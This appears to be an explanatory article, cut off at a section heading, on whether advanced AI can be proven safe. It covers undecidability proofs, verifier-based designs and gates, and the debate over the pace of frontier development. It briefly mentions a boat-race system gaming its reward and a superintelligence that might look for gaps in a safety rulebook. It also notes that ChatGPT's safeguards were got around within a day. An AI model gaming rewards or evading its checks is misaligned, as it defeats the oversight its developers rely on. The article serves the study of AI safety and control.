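# Whether an advanced AI can be programmed to ensure its own safety, and why developers press on without an answer

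## What the question asks and where it came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how to build AI systems that do not cause serious harm. One of its oldest problems concerns superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. People could not check each of its decisions, so its safety would have to come from its design or from work it did on itself. Nobody has settled whether either is possible. The second part of the question is why a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, keep raising the capability of their frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, without an answer. Business Standard reported after a run of security incidents in 2026 that these companies' own leaders think frontier AI may be advancing too quickly for safety measures to keep pace.

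### What "programmed to ensure its own safety" can mean

The phrase covers three different arrangements, and an argument against one of them can leave the others standing.

In the simplest version, the designers build in fixed rules. In a microwave oven, for example, a switch cuts the power when someone opens the door, whatever the settings. This works because the designers knew the danger in advance and a switch can detect an open door. "Do not harm people" is much harder to build in, because no switch detects harm. The nearest thing in current AI is the "constitution" behind Anthropic's Claude models. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing it as values and principles that the model reads and keeps in mind during every training task. Such a document shapes what the model learns, but it does not stop the model when it departs from those principles.

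A designer may instead try to prove that a system is safe before it runs. Railway engineers can do this for a junction. The points and signals have a finite number of positions, so the engineers can show that the equipment never gives two trains a clear signal onto the same stretch of track. They need a specification, which states precisely what the system must and must not do, and they need assumptions, such as that the brakes work and that drivers stop at red. Proof is harder for AI because some questions about programs are undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can answer them correctly for every program.

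Writing the specification is a separate difficulty. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) describes a working group he joined in October 2026, at an event of the nonprofit FAR.AI, to list the conditions under which it would make sense to let AI systems build their own successors. The members filled a spreadsheet with conditions. Some were concrete, such as reducing cybersecurity weaknesses; some were as broad as a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with the good of humanity; and one was that the resulting AI should not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the list was so wide-ranging because the members were picturing different futures. One person imagines today's AI with far greater skill at hacking and theorem-proving. Another imagines AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in terms people can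 follow, and a third imagines AI whose concepts people cannot grasp. A specification written with hacking in mind would cover few of the harms that an incomprehensible system might do.

The remaining arrangement leaves the safety work to the system. The closest everyday case is medicine, where doctors train and examine new doctors because few people outside the profession could judge whether a new surgeon is competent. An AI system would similarly look for flaws in itself, repair them, and check any successor it designed. When AI systems do most of this work, researchers call it automated alignment research, and they have begun to run experiments on it. Its appeal is that the checking might improve as the systems do. But a medical licence is only as reliable as the judgement of the first examiners, and Conitzer makes the same point about AI. He welcomes some help from AI systems but calls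 full automation "a contradiction in terms", because building the AI that takes over the research is itself alignment research. It would be the last such research that people do, and they would have to get it right unaided.

### Why nobody can read an AI system's aims from its code

The word "programmed" fits a microwave oven, whose behavior an engineer writes down, better than a frontier model, whose behavior comes mostly from training. Engineers write the training procedure, which starts with a neural network, a very large set of numbers that together turn a stretch of text into a guess about the next token (a word or part of a word). At first the numbers are random, so the guesses are worthless. The procedure compares each guess with the token that actually came next, works out for every number whether a slightly higher or lower value would have improved the guess, and adjusts the number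 slightly in that direction. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Further training then makes the model more likely to produce answers that human raters or automatic tests score highly.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a similar account. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he wrote that modern AI draws mostly on one simple, hard-to-interpret process, training a very large predictor on vast data. OpenAI tracks the progress of this process with log-perplexity, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, averaged over all the tokens in a text it has not seen. Lower values mean better prediction. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use step-by-step reasoning productively. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative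 abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

Engineers did not program those abilities, and Pachocki stresses that it was not obvious beforehand that they would appear at those levels. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but does not know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

A model's aims are harder to determine than its abilities. A finished model contains billions of numbers, none of them labelled with a purpose. Interpretability researchers try to work out what groups of these numbers do, so far with partial success. Researchers cannot infer the aims from the training either, because training usually rewards a proxy, something measurable that stands in for a property nobody can measure directly. In a well-known case, researchers wanted a system to finish a simulated boat race and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The system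 circled indefinitely, hitting the same targets, because that scored more than finishing.

The boat is a small failure of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Alignment might not be enough for safety. In the OpenAI essay *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, write that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Conitzer compares this to owning a dog. The owner may want the best for the dog, but cannot usefully ask it whether the household should move to Japan or to Turkey.

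### Guarantee, assurance and self-improvement

Distinguishing a guarantee from an assurance clears up much of the confusion. A guarantee is a proof that, under stated assumptions, a system will never cause a specified kind of harm. An assurance is evidence that harm is unlikely, without proof that it is impossible. Airline passengers rely on assurance. Test flights, inspections and accident records show that a crash is very unlikely, but no one claims it is impossible.

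When developers speak carefully, they promise assurance. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to precisely zero, but that with the right choices developers "can make them very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems in practice for today's systems, but he doubts whether good execution and moderate caution will still suffice later. His doubt is fair, because a developer who wants assurance about a superintelligence has only weaker systems to test, whereas an aircraft maker can test the aircraft that passengers will board.

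The gap widens if the systems start to change themselves. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable AI systems, which then do the same. It comes in degrees. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei distinguishes AI that assists with development from full self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human participation. OpenAI says that the full form is not happening today. Its researchers hand a good deal of work to AI agents, but Fortune (2026) reports that people still set the research priorities, and that a person stepped in at least once in over half of the successful agent jobs lasting four to eight hours.

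Conitzer worries about a case between assistance and full self-improvement, in which the AI does all the work and people only approve each step. He compares it to a bail hearing in which an opaque computer system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". He argues that if experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple system in a familiar setting, people will find it hard to resist a superhuman AI that vouches for a still more capable one.

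### From Asimov's laws to OpenAI's 2023 plan

Fiction introduced a wide public to the idea of making machines safe by building rules into them. In 1942 Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. Asimov used the laws largely to show how they go wrong. In "Runaround", the story that first sets them out, a man on Mercury casually orders an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. The robot's makers have given it an unusually strong drive to protect itself, which exactly balances the weak order. The robot circles the pool without breaking any of the laws, while the men who need the selenium wait.

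In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He added a less often quoted condition, that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. The idea that an AI might do its own safety work is therefore as old as the idea that it might improve itself.

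Eliezer Yudkowsky took up both ideas under the name "Friendly AI", which he coined in the early 2000s. He argued that designers must build in the goal of not harming people from the start, while expecting their design to contain mistakes and the system to keep changing. Because a fixed list of rules would fail under these conditions, designers needed a mechanism that kept the system's goals friendly through every change. In one version of the proposal, a first AI would study human nature and then produce the AI that humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Steve Omohundro, another early writer on the subject, suggested that each provably safe generation of AI could help build the next. The magazine editors Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman replied that nobody could ever guarantee friendly behaviour, because better software and more computing power do not solve ethical problems.

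All of this was theory until companies had systems that might do some of the work. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results on reasoning models persuaded him that he would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in his lifetime. That July, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it on a great deal of computing power, and have it work out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI set a target of four years and promised the effort a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it and spread the remaining members among other groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had been losing out to products.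 Conitzer reports that the idea of an automated alignment researcher remains popular among safety-minded people in and around the frontier companies.

### Two positions on pace

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, says safe development depends on three abilities: to develop new levels of capability safely, to track and forecast the risk, and to hold development back when safety requires it. Most people in this debate want all three, but they disagree about whether the ability to build safely can be developed ahead of capability or has to grow along with it.

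One side holds that developers must show that a more capable system would be safe before they build it. People learn from accidents with most technologies, but an accident with a superintelligence might leave nobody able to learn from it. Weaker systems give limited evidence because they lack the abilities that matter most, and new abilities have repeatedly appeared without warning. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, pictures someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The driver has no idea where the edge is, so slowing to 50 does not help and the driver has to stop. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that very small risk probably requires many years of slowdown. He does not expect a reliable way to align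 superintelligence within a year or two, even if AI speeds up the research. Conitzer argues that people cannot assert that recursive self-improvement is safe as long as they do not understand the risks.

The other side holds that people learn how to make AI safe by building it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, and calls current models a "gold mine" of insight into what goes wrong. A defender of progress can add that if today's failures could not have been studied on yesterday's models, a developer who waits for proof is waiting for knowledge that only the next models will provide. Delay also harms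 people, and Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Others might build the technology first and with less care. And people may need capable AI to protect them from other AI. Pachocki, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), calls this the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, though he adds that it must not become an excuse for recklessness.

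In late 2026 the leading companies were still building AI, with some restraint. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, on 30 November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It also said that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence should exceed people but called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and neither company offered a guarantee of safety.

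## Proofs that no general test for safe programs exists

A company that wanted to guarantee the safety of its AI would have to check the system before running it. Ideally it would use a general test that could take the code of any program and determine correctly, in finite time, whether that program will ever do harm. A half-page proof based on a result from 1936 shows that nobody can build such a test. Researchers accept the proof but disagree about what it means for AI, because a developer does not have to judge every possible program.

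### The halting problem

Some programs stop and others run forever. The code often makes clear which will happen, but not always. For example, a program of a few lines could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop when it reaches one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that there is no such number. Nobody has proved it or found a counterexample, so nobody knows whether the program would ever stop.

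The halting problem is to find one procedure that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. The modern form of the argument supposes that a perfect halting tester exists, then uses it to build a program, here called Contrary, that defeats it. Contrary takes a program's code as input and runs the tester to find out whether that program would stop when given its own code. If the tester's answer is "stops", Contrary loops forever. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops.

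When Contrary runs on its own code, it loops if the tester predicts that it will stop, and stops if the tester predicts that it will loop. The tester is wrong either way, so it is not perfect. A faster computer or a better tester would not help, because the argument depends only on the tester's answer.

If a program eventually stops, running it for long enough will prove that it does. But a program that has run for a year may still stop in the next minute, so watching it can never prove that it will run forever. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) compares this to watching a kettle, since waiting can confirm that it boils but never that it won't.

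In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to nearly every question about what programs do. He proved that if a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can tell correctly for every program whether the program has it. "Never outputs an odd number" is one such property, and safety is another, because it depends on what the program does. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than a hundred lines, which anyone can check by counting.

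### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied this to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They used a reduction, which shows that anyone who could solve a new problem could also solve an old one that has no solution.

1. Suppose that a perfect harm tester exists. Given any program and any input, it always finishes, and it answers "yes" if running the program on that input would harm people and "no" if it would not.
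2. Pick any program T and any input I. T works in isolation from the outside world, so it cannot harm anyone itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, with two instructions. The first is to run T on I. The second is to do something harmful, such as opening the floodgates of a dam.
4. HaltHarm gets to the floodgates only if T finishes. It therefore does harm if T stops, and does none if T runs forever.
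5. Give HaltHarm to the harm tester. A "yes" means that T stops on I, and a "no" means that T runs forever.
6. Since T and I could be anything, the harm tester would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so there is no perfect harm tester.

For example, Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and opens a safe if it finds one. Every trial run looks harmless, but an inspector would have to prove the conjecture to certify that the program will never open the safe.

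To extend the theorem from programs in general to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any program, that the state of the world may present it with any program as input, and that at least one harmful action is open to it. Predicting the machine would then be as hard as predicting every program. They conclude that no procedure can solve what they call the containment problem, which is to let the machine act when its actions would be harmless and stop it when they would not. They also conclude from Rice's theorem that no general test could determine whether a machine is superintelligent.

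Alfonseca and colleagues make a weaker claim in their closing discussion than in their title. They write that in the best case a checker would have an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". They also point out that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee. Nobody can prove that opening a phone app will not lead to a nuclear launch, yet people use their phones anyway. They doubt that such practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but admit that computability theory cannot settle this.

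Popular accounts of the paper left out much of that caution. The peer-reviewed Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the paper in January 2021, and the press covered it widely. The following month, researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. They complained that many popular summaries treated the paper as a proof that nobody can design complex AI without unintended consequences. If that were true, they added, there would be a case for moving money out of AI safety research and formal verification, the established field that proves software correct.

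### One program or all programs

CSER's main objection is that the theorem rules out a safety test that works for every program, while engineers work on particular programs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is entirely predictable. Engineers have also proved that much larger programs, including an operating system, do what their specifications require.

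People can sometimes settle individual cases without a general method, and an example that Alfonseca and colleagues chose for the opposite purpose supports this. They discuss busy beavers, simple abstract machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. When they wrote, nobody had managed to prove whether about 40 of the machines with just five internal states ever stop. In 2024 an online group of volunteers settled all of the five-state cases by devising new arguments for the hardest ones. Settling them all took decades, though, and a frontier model is vastly bigger than a five-state machine.

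CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. Designers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and the problems people want solved are not arbitrary either. A person with pencil and paper can also simulate any program, given enough time, and nobody concludes that people are unpredictable in principle. Restricting the programs an AI can run has become less practical since 2021. Many AI agents now do much of their work by writing and running code, so forbidding them to run unchecked code would make them less useful.

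A tester may also reject any program it cannot show to be safe. Compilers for some programming languages already reject any program they cannot show to be free of certain memory errors, even though some of those programs would have run well. Pérez-Acle works out that such a tester needs a checkable list that includes every program it must accept and none that it must reject. The list may include or omit any other program.

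A gatekeeper whose rulebook never certifies an unsafe program will always reject some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct such a harmless program for any rulebook of this kind. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. The rulebook can never certify it, so the search never succeeds and the program never opens the safe. The gatekeeper therefore has to reject a harmless program. Such programs seem to be rare unless someone builds them on purpose. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found the obstruction to be "adversarial rather than typical". This is reassuring for ordinary software, but less so for a superintelligence, which might look for gaps in the rulebook.

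Some rules are harder to check than others. An observer can see a program break the rule "never open the safe". With the rule "every customer must eventually get an answer", an observer can never catch a violation, because the answer might still come, and can't confirm from any finite record that the program will keep the rule. The inaction clause in Asimov's first law is a rule of this second kind.

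### Machines that always stop

The reduction depends on programs that may run forever, so a designer can try to avoid this problem by building only machines that always stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that a single pass through an ordinary neural network always finishes, because the network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations. If its input is L bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2^L possible inputs, and a second program, the judge, would accept or reject each output. Designers could also combine parts they have proved safe, using only combinations that preserve the proof.

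A canal lock is a small example of how complete such a check can be. The lock is a chamber with an upper gate and a lower gate, in which boats rise or sink with the water. The two gates must never be open at the same time. Suppose a controller opens the upper gate only when the water is high and the lower gate is closed, opens the lower gate only when the water is low and the upper gate is closed, and changes the water level only when both gates are closed. Each gate is open or closed and the water is high or low, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conceivable states. An inspector can start with both gates closed and the water low, and write down every move the rules allow.

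| State of the lock | Allowed moves |
|---|---|
| Both gates closed, water low | Open the lower gate, or fill the chamber |
| Lower gate open, water low | Close the lower gate |
| Both gates closed, water high | Open the upper gate, or empty the chamber |
| Upper gate open, water high | Close the upper gate |

Every move leads to another state in the table, so the controller can never reach the other four. No state in the table has both gates open. This guarantees that the gates will never both be open, however long the lock operates, even though nobody has watched it for more than a minute.

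The method becomes impractical as memory grows, because each additional bit doubles the number of states. A machine with 300 bits has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. A cleverer checker can't always find a shortcut, either. Pérez-Acle considers programs with a time limit and builds one that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. A checker that finishes well before the time limit is therefore wrong about this program, so one that is always right must sometimes take about as long as running the program in a sealed test environment.

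Melo and colleagues suggest a less demanding arrangement, in which a judge checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. Somebody still has to specify what the judge should count as harm. Another problem arises when developers turn a model into an agent by feeding its outputs back to it as new inputs. The loop may never stop, even though each pass does, and a judge that checks outputs one at a time does not assess the combined effect of a long series. Melo and colleagues would force the whole system to stop after a set number of steps, which limits what it can do over time.

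A later, peer-reviewed version of this work appeared in the journal Scientific Reports as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. The preprint acknowledges that a checker could in principle decide whether a machine that always stops is aligned, but might find that it is misaligned.

A restricted system also loses generality. The lock controller is safe partly because it can only run a lock, and the proof does not cover a gate that jams half open, which is not among the eight states. Alfonseca and colleagues think a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not be restricted in this way. CSER thinks it could. Nobody has proved either view, and the designs for provably safe AI in the next section are attempts to find out how much ability a restricted system can keep.

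### Stronger claims since 2025

Several recent papers make stronger claims than Alfonseca and colleagues did, and some claim that safe and capable AI is mathematically impossible. Those by Yao, Gumbau Mezquita, Großmann and Pérez-Acle are preprints, so they have not been through a journal's peer review. The argument in each of them depends mostly on one assumption.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) offers five impossibility proofs. The best supported one concerns how much computation it takes to check that a system is safe. Yao counts a system as safe only if it avoids catastrophe on every possible input, and argues that verifying this is coNP-complete. In problems of this kind, a counterexample is easy to confirm once somebody finds it, but showing that none exists may, as far as anyone knows, take an astronomically long time. The result depends on requiring proof in the worst case. Chip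 designers often solve problems in the same class, because the chips they actually build are not the worst case.

Yao's other proofs are weaker. In one, Yao argues that the safe settings of a network take up zero volume among all possible settings, provided that at least one safety rule depends on facts missing from the training data. But volume only measures the chance of picking a safe setting at random, and training does not pick settings at random. Similarly, the whole numbers take up zero length on the number line, but anyone can deliberately pick one. Yao also claims that safety rules hold too much incompressible information for any feasible network to store, which contradicts the preprint's description of safety elsewhere as "a highly compressible concept".

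Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, argues that catastrophic failure is inevitable in any useful neural network. A universal approximator is a type of network that, if large enough, can imitate any continuous function as closely as required. The argument depends on defining a "catastrophe" as a point where a tiny change in the input causes a large change in the output. Such points can be dangerous. For example, researchers have made image classifiers badly wrong by altering photographs too slightly for a person to notice. But such points can also prevent harm, as when a fuse protects a house by blowing at 13 amps.

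The mathematics also has a gap. Yao cites a theorem by Hassler Whitney to claim that such points lie densely throughout almost every smooth function. But by Whitney's theorem, the singularities of a typical smooth map from one plane to another are folds along curves and isolated cusps, so most of the plane is free of them. Several of the proofs are only sketches. One corollary is that any AI able to solve the alignment problem must itself be unaligned. If true, this would rule out automated alignment research, but it depends on the same confusion of sensitivity with harm.

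Gumbau Mezquita's June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, stays closer to established theorems and responds directly to Melo and colleagues. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a checker can in principle verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, but if the system then rewrites itself, that verification covers only the old version. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether it will still be safe after its next change. On this account, using a second AI as a supervisor does not help, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be just as general and would need a supervisor of its own.

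All this assumes that artificial general intelligence, AI with the breadth of human ability, must be able to run any program and change itself without limit. A system allowed to rewrite everything except a fixed output filter would still learn, and nobody would have to verify the filter again after each change. Gumbau Mezquita would reply that such a system has given up some of its generality. That may be right, but it makes the result a trade-off and does not show that the less general system would be too weak to be useful. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, also from 2026, similarly argues that sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable ways. It relies on Turing's theorem and on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. It also assumes that general intelligence needs that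 much expressiveness.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, November 2026) is a position paper and contains no new theorem. By "solvable" Großmann means that someone can guarantee alignment across open-ended deployment, in every situation that may arise once people use a system freely. He accepts that developers can solve narrow, well-specified alignment problems. The hardness results he collects are relevant to the broader guarantee. In one of them, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Sarah Ball and colleagues constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones.

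Großmann also considers whether approximate alignment might be good enough, and answers that rare failures add up. A system that fails harmfully once in ten million uses would do so a hundred times a day if people used it a billion times a day. This is a serious problem for assurance, though how serious depends on the damage each failure does. A hundred successful attacks on hospitals would be far worse than a hundred rude replies. His last argument is that individually aligned systems can still cause harm together. For example, if each one helps a person file a reasonable complaint, the office that handles complaints could be overwhelmed.

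Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks a different kind of question, namely how much communication alignment would take. The paper first appeared as a preprint in February 2025. It models people and AI systems as rational agents who exchange messages until their estimates of how good each outcome is are close enough. If two agents start with the same prior beliefs, an earlier result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson shows that the number of messages does not depend on how complicated the task is. Nayebi drops the shared starting point, because an AI will not begin with the same beliefs as everyone it works with. Up to a constant factor, the number of messages is then at most

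MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²),

where M is the number of tasks, N the number of agents, D the number of situations that can arise in the largest task, ε the disagreement allowed and δ the allowed chance of failure.

This formula implies that the agents will reach agreement, which is a positive result. The difficulty is the size of D. A task with 50 independent yes-or-no features has 2^50 situations, about a million billion, and two agents might need a comparable number of messages. Nayebi also proves that no method of exchanging messages can avoid a large amount of communication when the number of tasks or agents grows exponentially. None of these problems is undecidable. The pessimistic results assume that the agents share no prior beliefs and must cover the whole space of tasks, so the natural remedy is to give an AI fewer, narrower tasks. Agreement also does not guarantee safety, because a person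 and an AI can agree on a plan that turns out badly.

### Is anything short of 100% too little?

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that nothing less than complete proof of safety would be enough for the most general systems, even if such proof is out of reach. He accepts that people can fully verify simple AI, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses. For a superintelligence that improves itself, he argues, the best anyone can hope for is "safer AI", and where human extinction is possible "there is no such thing as partial safety". He also puts the burden of proof on the optimists, since computer scientists normally check that a problem has a solution before investing in it, and nobody has shown that this one does.

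Yampolskiy's formal proof that AI is uncontrollable, published in a journal, does not fully support his conclusion. In their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, later published in ACM Computing Surveys, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) rate the proof as valid "under degenerate conditions". It concerns an AI that carries out every order literally, and it relies on orders that refer to themselves, such as "disobey this order", which nobody can obey. They note that the same proof would show that people are uncontrollable too, and would even rule out self-control.

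The step from "not 100% safe" to "not safe enough" is a judgement about risk and does not follow from any theorem. The usual objection is that no technology is 100% safe, and that people accept vaccines, power stations and aircraft when the risk is small and the benefit is large. Yampolskiy can answer that extinction leaves nobody to learn from the accident, and that even a small yearly risk of it builds up if it never shrinks. At a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of disaster is about 9.5% within a century and about 63% within a thousand years.

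If the annual risk starts at 0.1% and halves every year as people learn more, the total risk stays below 0.2% forever, although it is never zero in any year. So a developer who cannot reach 100% safety might still reach a level that most people would accept, but only if the risk falls while the systems grow more capable. Finding out whether it would requires evidence about actual systems, and the halting problem has no bearing on it.

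## Designs meant to carry a proof of safety

No test can judge every program, but a developer could choose to run only programs that come with a proof of safety. Engineers can already produce such proofs for something as small as a canal lock. Several research programmes are trying to extend the method to AI by having an independent checker approve whatever an AI does. Earlier, researchers studied whether an AI could approve its own successors in this way, and found that the idea conflicts with a theorem from 1955. A more modest aim is an AI that lets people correct it when its design turns out to be wrong.

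### A checker between the AI and the world

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof is the most powerful tool people have for controlling an AI cleverer than themselves. Even a superintelligence cannot prove a false theorem, and checking a proof takes far less skill than finding one. Similarly, a hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute and find any mistakes, however brilliant the player.

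Tegmark and Omohundro's main building block is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. It is software that comes with a proof that it will meet a stated specification when run. Computer chips would run only this code, and a DNA synthesiser would not start without a proof that its product was safe. They expect that most of this code will not consist of neural networks, because the inner workings of a language model look too messy to verify. An AI would discover a useful algorithm, and AI tools would then rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof attached. People would keep control of the specification.

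The following year both men joined a larger group that proposed a more flexible version. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) allows the AI to remain a black box, provided that something else checks what it does. The check needs three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the outputs meet the specification if the world model is right.

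For example, suppose an AI decides when the electric cars on a street will charge, and the street's transformer can carry 100 kilowatts. In the world model, each charging car might draw 7 kilowatts and the houses together anything from 20 to 60. The specification is that the total never exceeds 100. When the AI proposes charging five cars at once, the verifier calculates the worst case, 60 + 5 × 7 = 95, and approves the plan. Six cars could bring the total to 102, so it rejects that plan. The check doesn't depend on how the AI arrived at either plan or what the AI's aims are.

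The model gives a range for the houses' power use because nobody can predict when people will boil their kettles. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behaviour in general. The model lists everything people might do, rather than forecasting what they will do, and the verifier checks every case. This makes the system less useful. On a quiet night, when the houses draw only 20 kilowatts, eleven cars could charge safely, but the verifier still allows only five.

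Each part can be more or less rigorous. A world model may be an opaque simulator learned from data, a set of equations audited by human experts, or a description proved consistent with physics. A specification may be an English sentence that another AI interprets, or a precise rule about one narrow property. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and consider the guarantee strong only at 8 or above. Ordinary testing is near the bottom of the scale, because testers may miss the dangerous case. ChatGPT was tested for months before its release, yet people found ways around its safeguards within a day.

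They would also keep monitoring the system once it was running. In the street, a meter could check whether the actual load stayed within the range in the model, and a simple backup controller could take over if it didn't. The backup has to suit the job. Cutting the power to a self-driving car's controller on a motorway would cause an accident, so the backup has to bring the car to a stop.

### What engineers have verified so far

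The neural networks that engineers have verified are tiny compared with frontier models. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues studied an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones, made up of 45 networks with 300 artificial neurons each. They proved that nearly all of these networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated distances and speeds. Each network has about 13,000 adjustable numbers, whereas a frontier model probably has hundreds of billions or more. The rule was also unusually easy to write down, because each network takes only five numbers as input, such as distance and speed.

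Engineers have gone further with conventional software. The best-known case is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of C code and originally took roughly twenty person-years to prove. In a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, professional attackers then tried to break into vehicles, including a helicopter, that used seL4 and other verified parts. The verified parts held up, according to *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), but the work of proof has tended to grow disproportionately with the size of the system. In June 2026, the project behind Lean, a popular language for writing machine-checked proofs, reported that one standard way of turning programs into statements to prove "has not scaled so far" (Lean, 2026).

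Google DeepMind then showed how much AI can reduce the labour. In November 2026 its researchers announced a proof about the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Human experts reviewed every specification, and AI agents wrote the proofs. The work took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). About 1.2 million lines of Lean deal with the reasoning behind the encryption, and Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that another 5.3 million connect it to the individual instructions the processor carries out. That connection matters because many security flaws arise when programmers turn a sound design into code. As a test, the researchers put two previously repaired bugs back into a copy of the code, and both times the agents proved that the altered version was insecure.

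Tom's Hardware calls the proof complete, but other reports describe its limits. Libnanews' *Signal* explains that the 6.5 million lines depend on about 26,000 that people must take on trust, which describe the machine and define "secure". The proof also assumes that the most basic encryption routines work, and it covers only one software library on one type of processor. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* adds that the researchers built on Signal's own earlier proofs and that extending the method to large programs needs further work. Even so, people now have to trust only about one line in 250, and a small program can check the rest. Ammann expects this to become the usual pattern, with trust concentrated in specifications and assumptions.

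Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would soon take over the hard work of finding proofs, and they appear to have been right. DeepMind used AI agents to write a proof that verified a messaging library, but it did not verify the agents themselves. Nobody has published a comparable proof about the behaviour of a frontier model.

Safety proofs for AI agents tend to cover a gate around the agent. *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) describes a programming language from McCann's own company, in which a program cannot act directly and can only write a request, such as "refund £40 to this customer". The gate compares the request with fixed rules, records its decision, and then allows the action, blocks it or passes it to a person. This avoids Rice's theorem, because the gate checks a short piece of data and does not have to predict what a program will do. McCann reports 454 machine-checked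 theorems, including one that no action takes place without a recorded approval. The theorems do not show that a customer deserved a refund, or rule out fraud made up of many refunds that were each permitted.

### The British programme changes course

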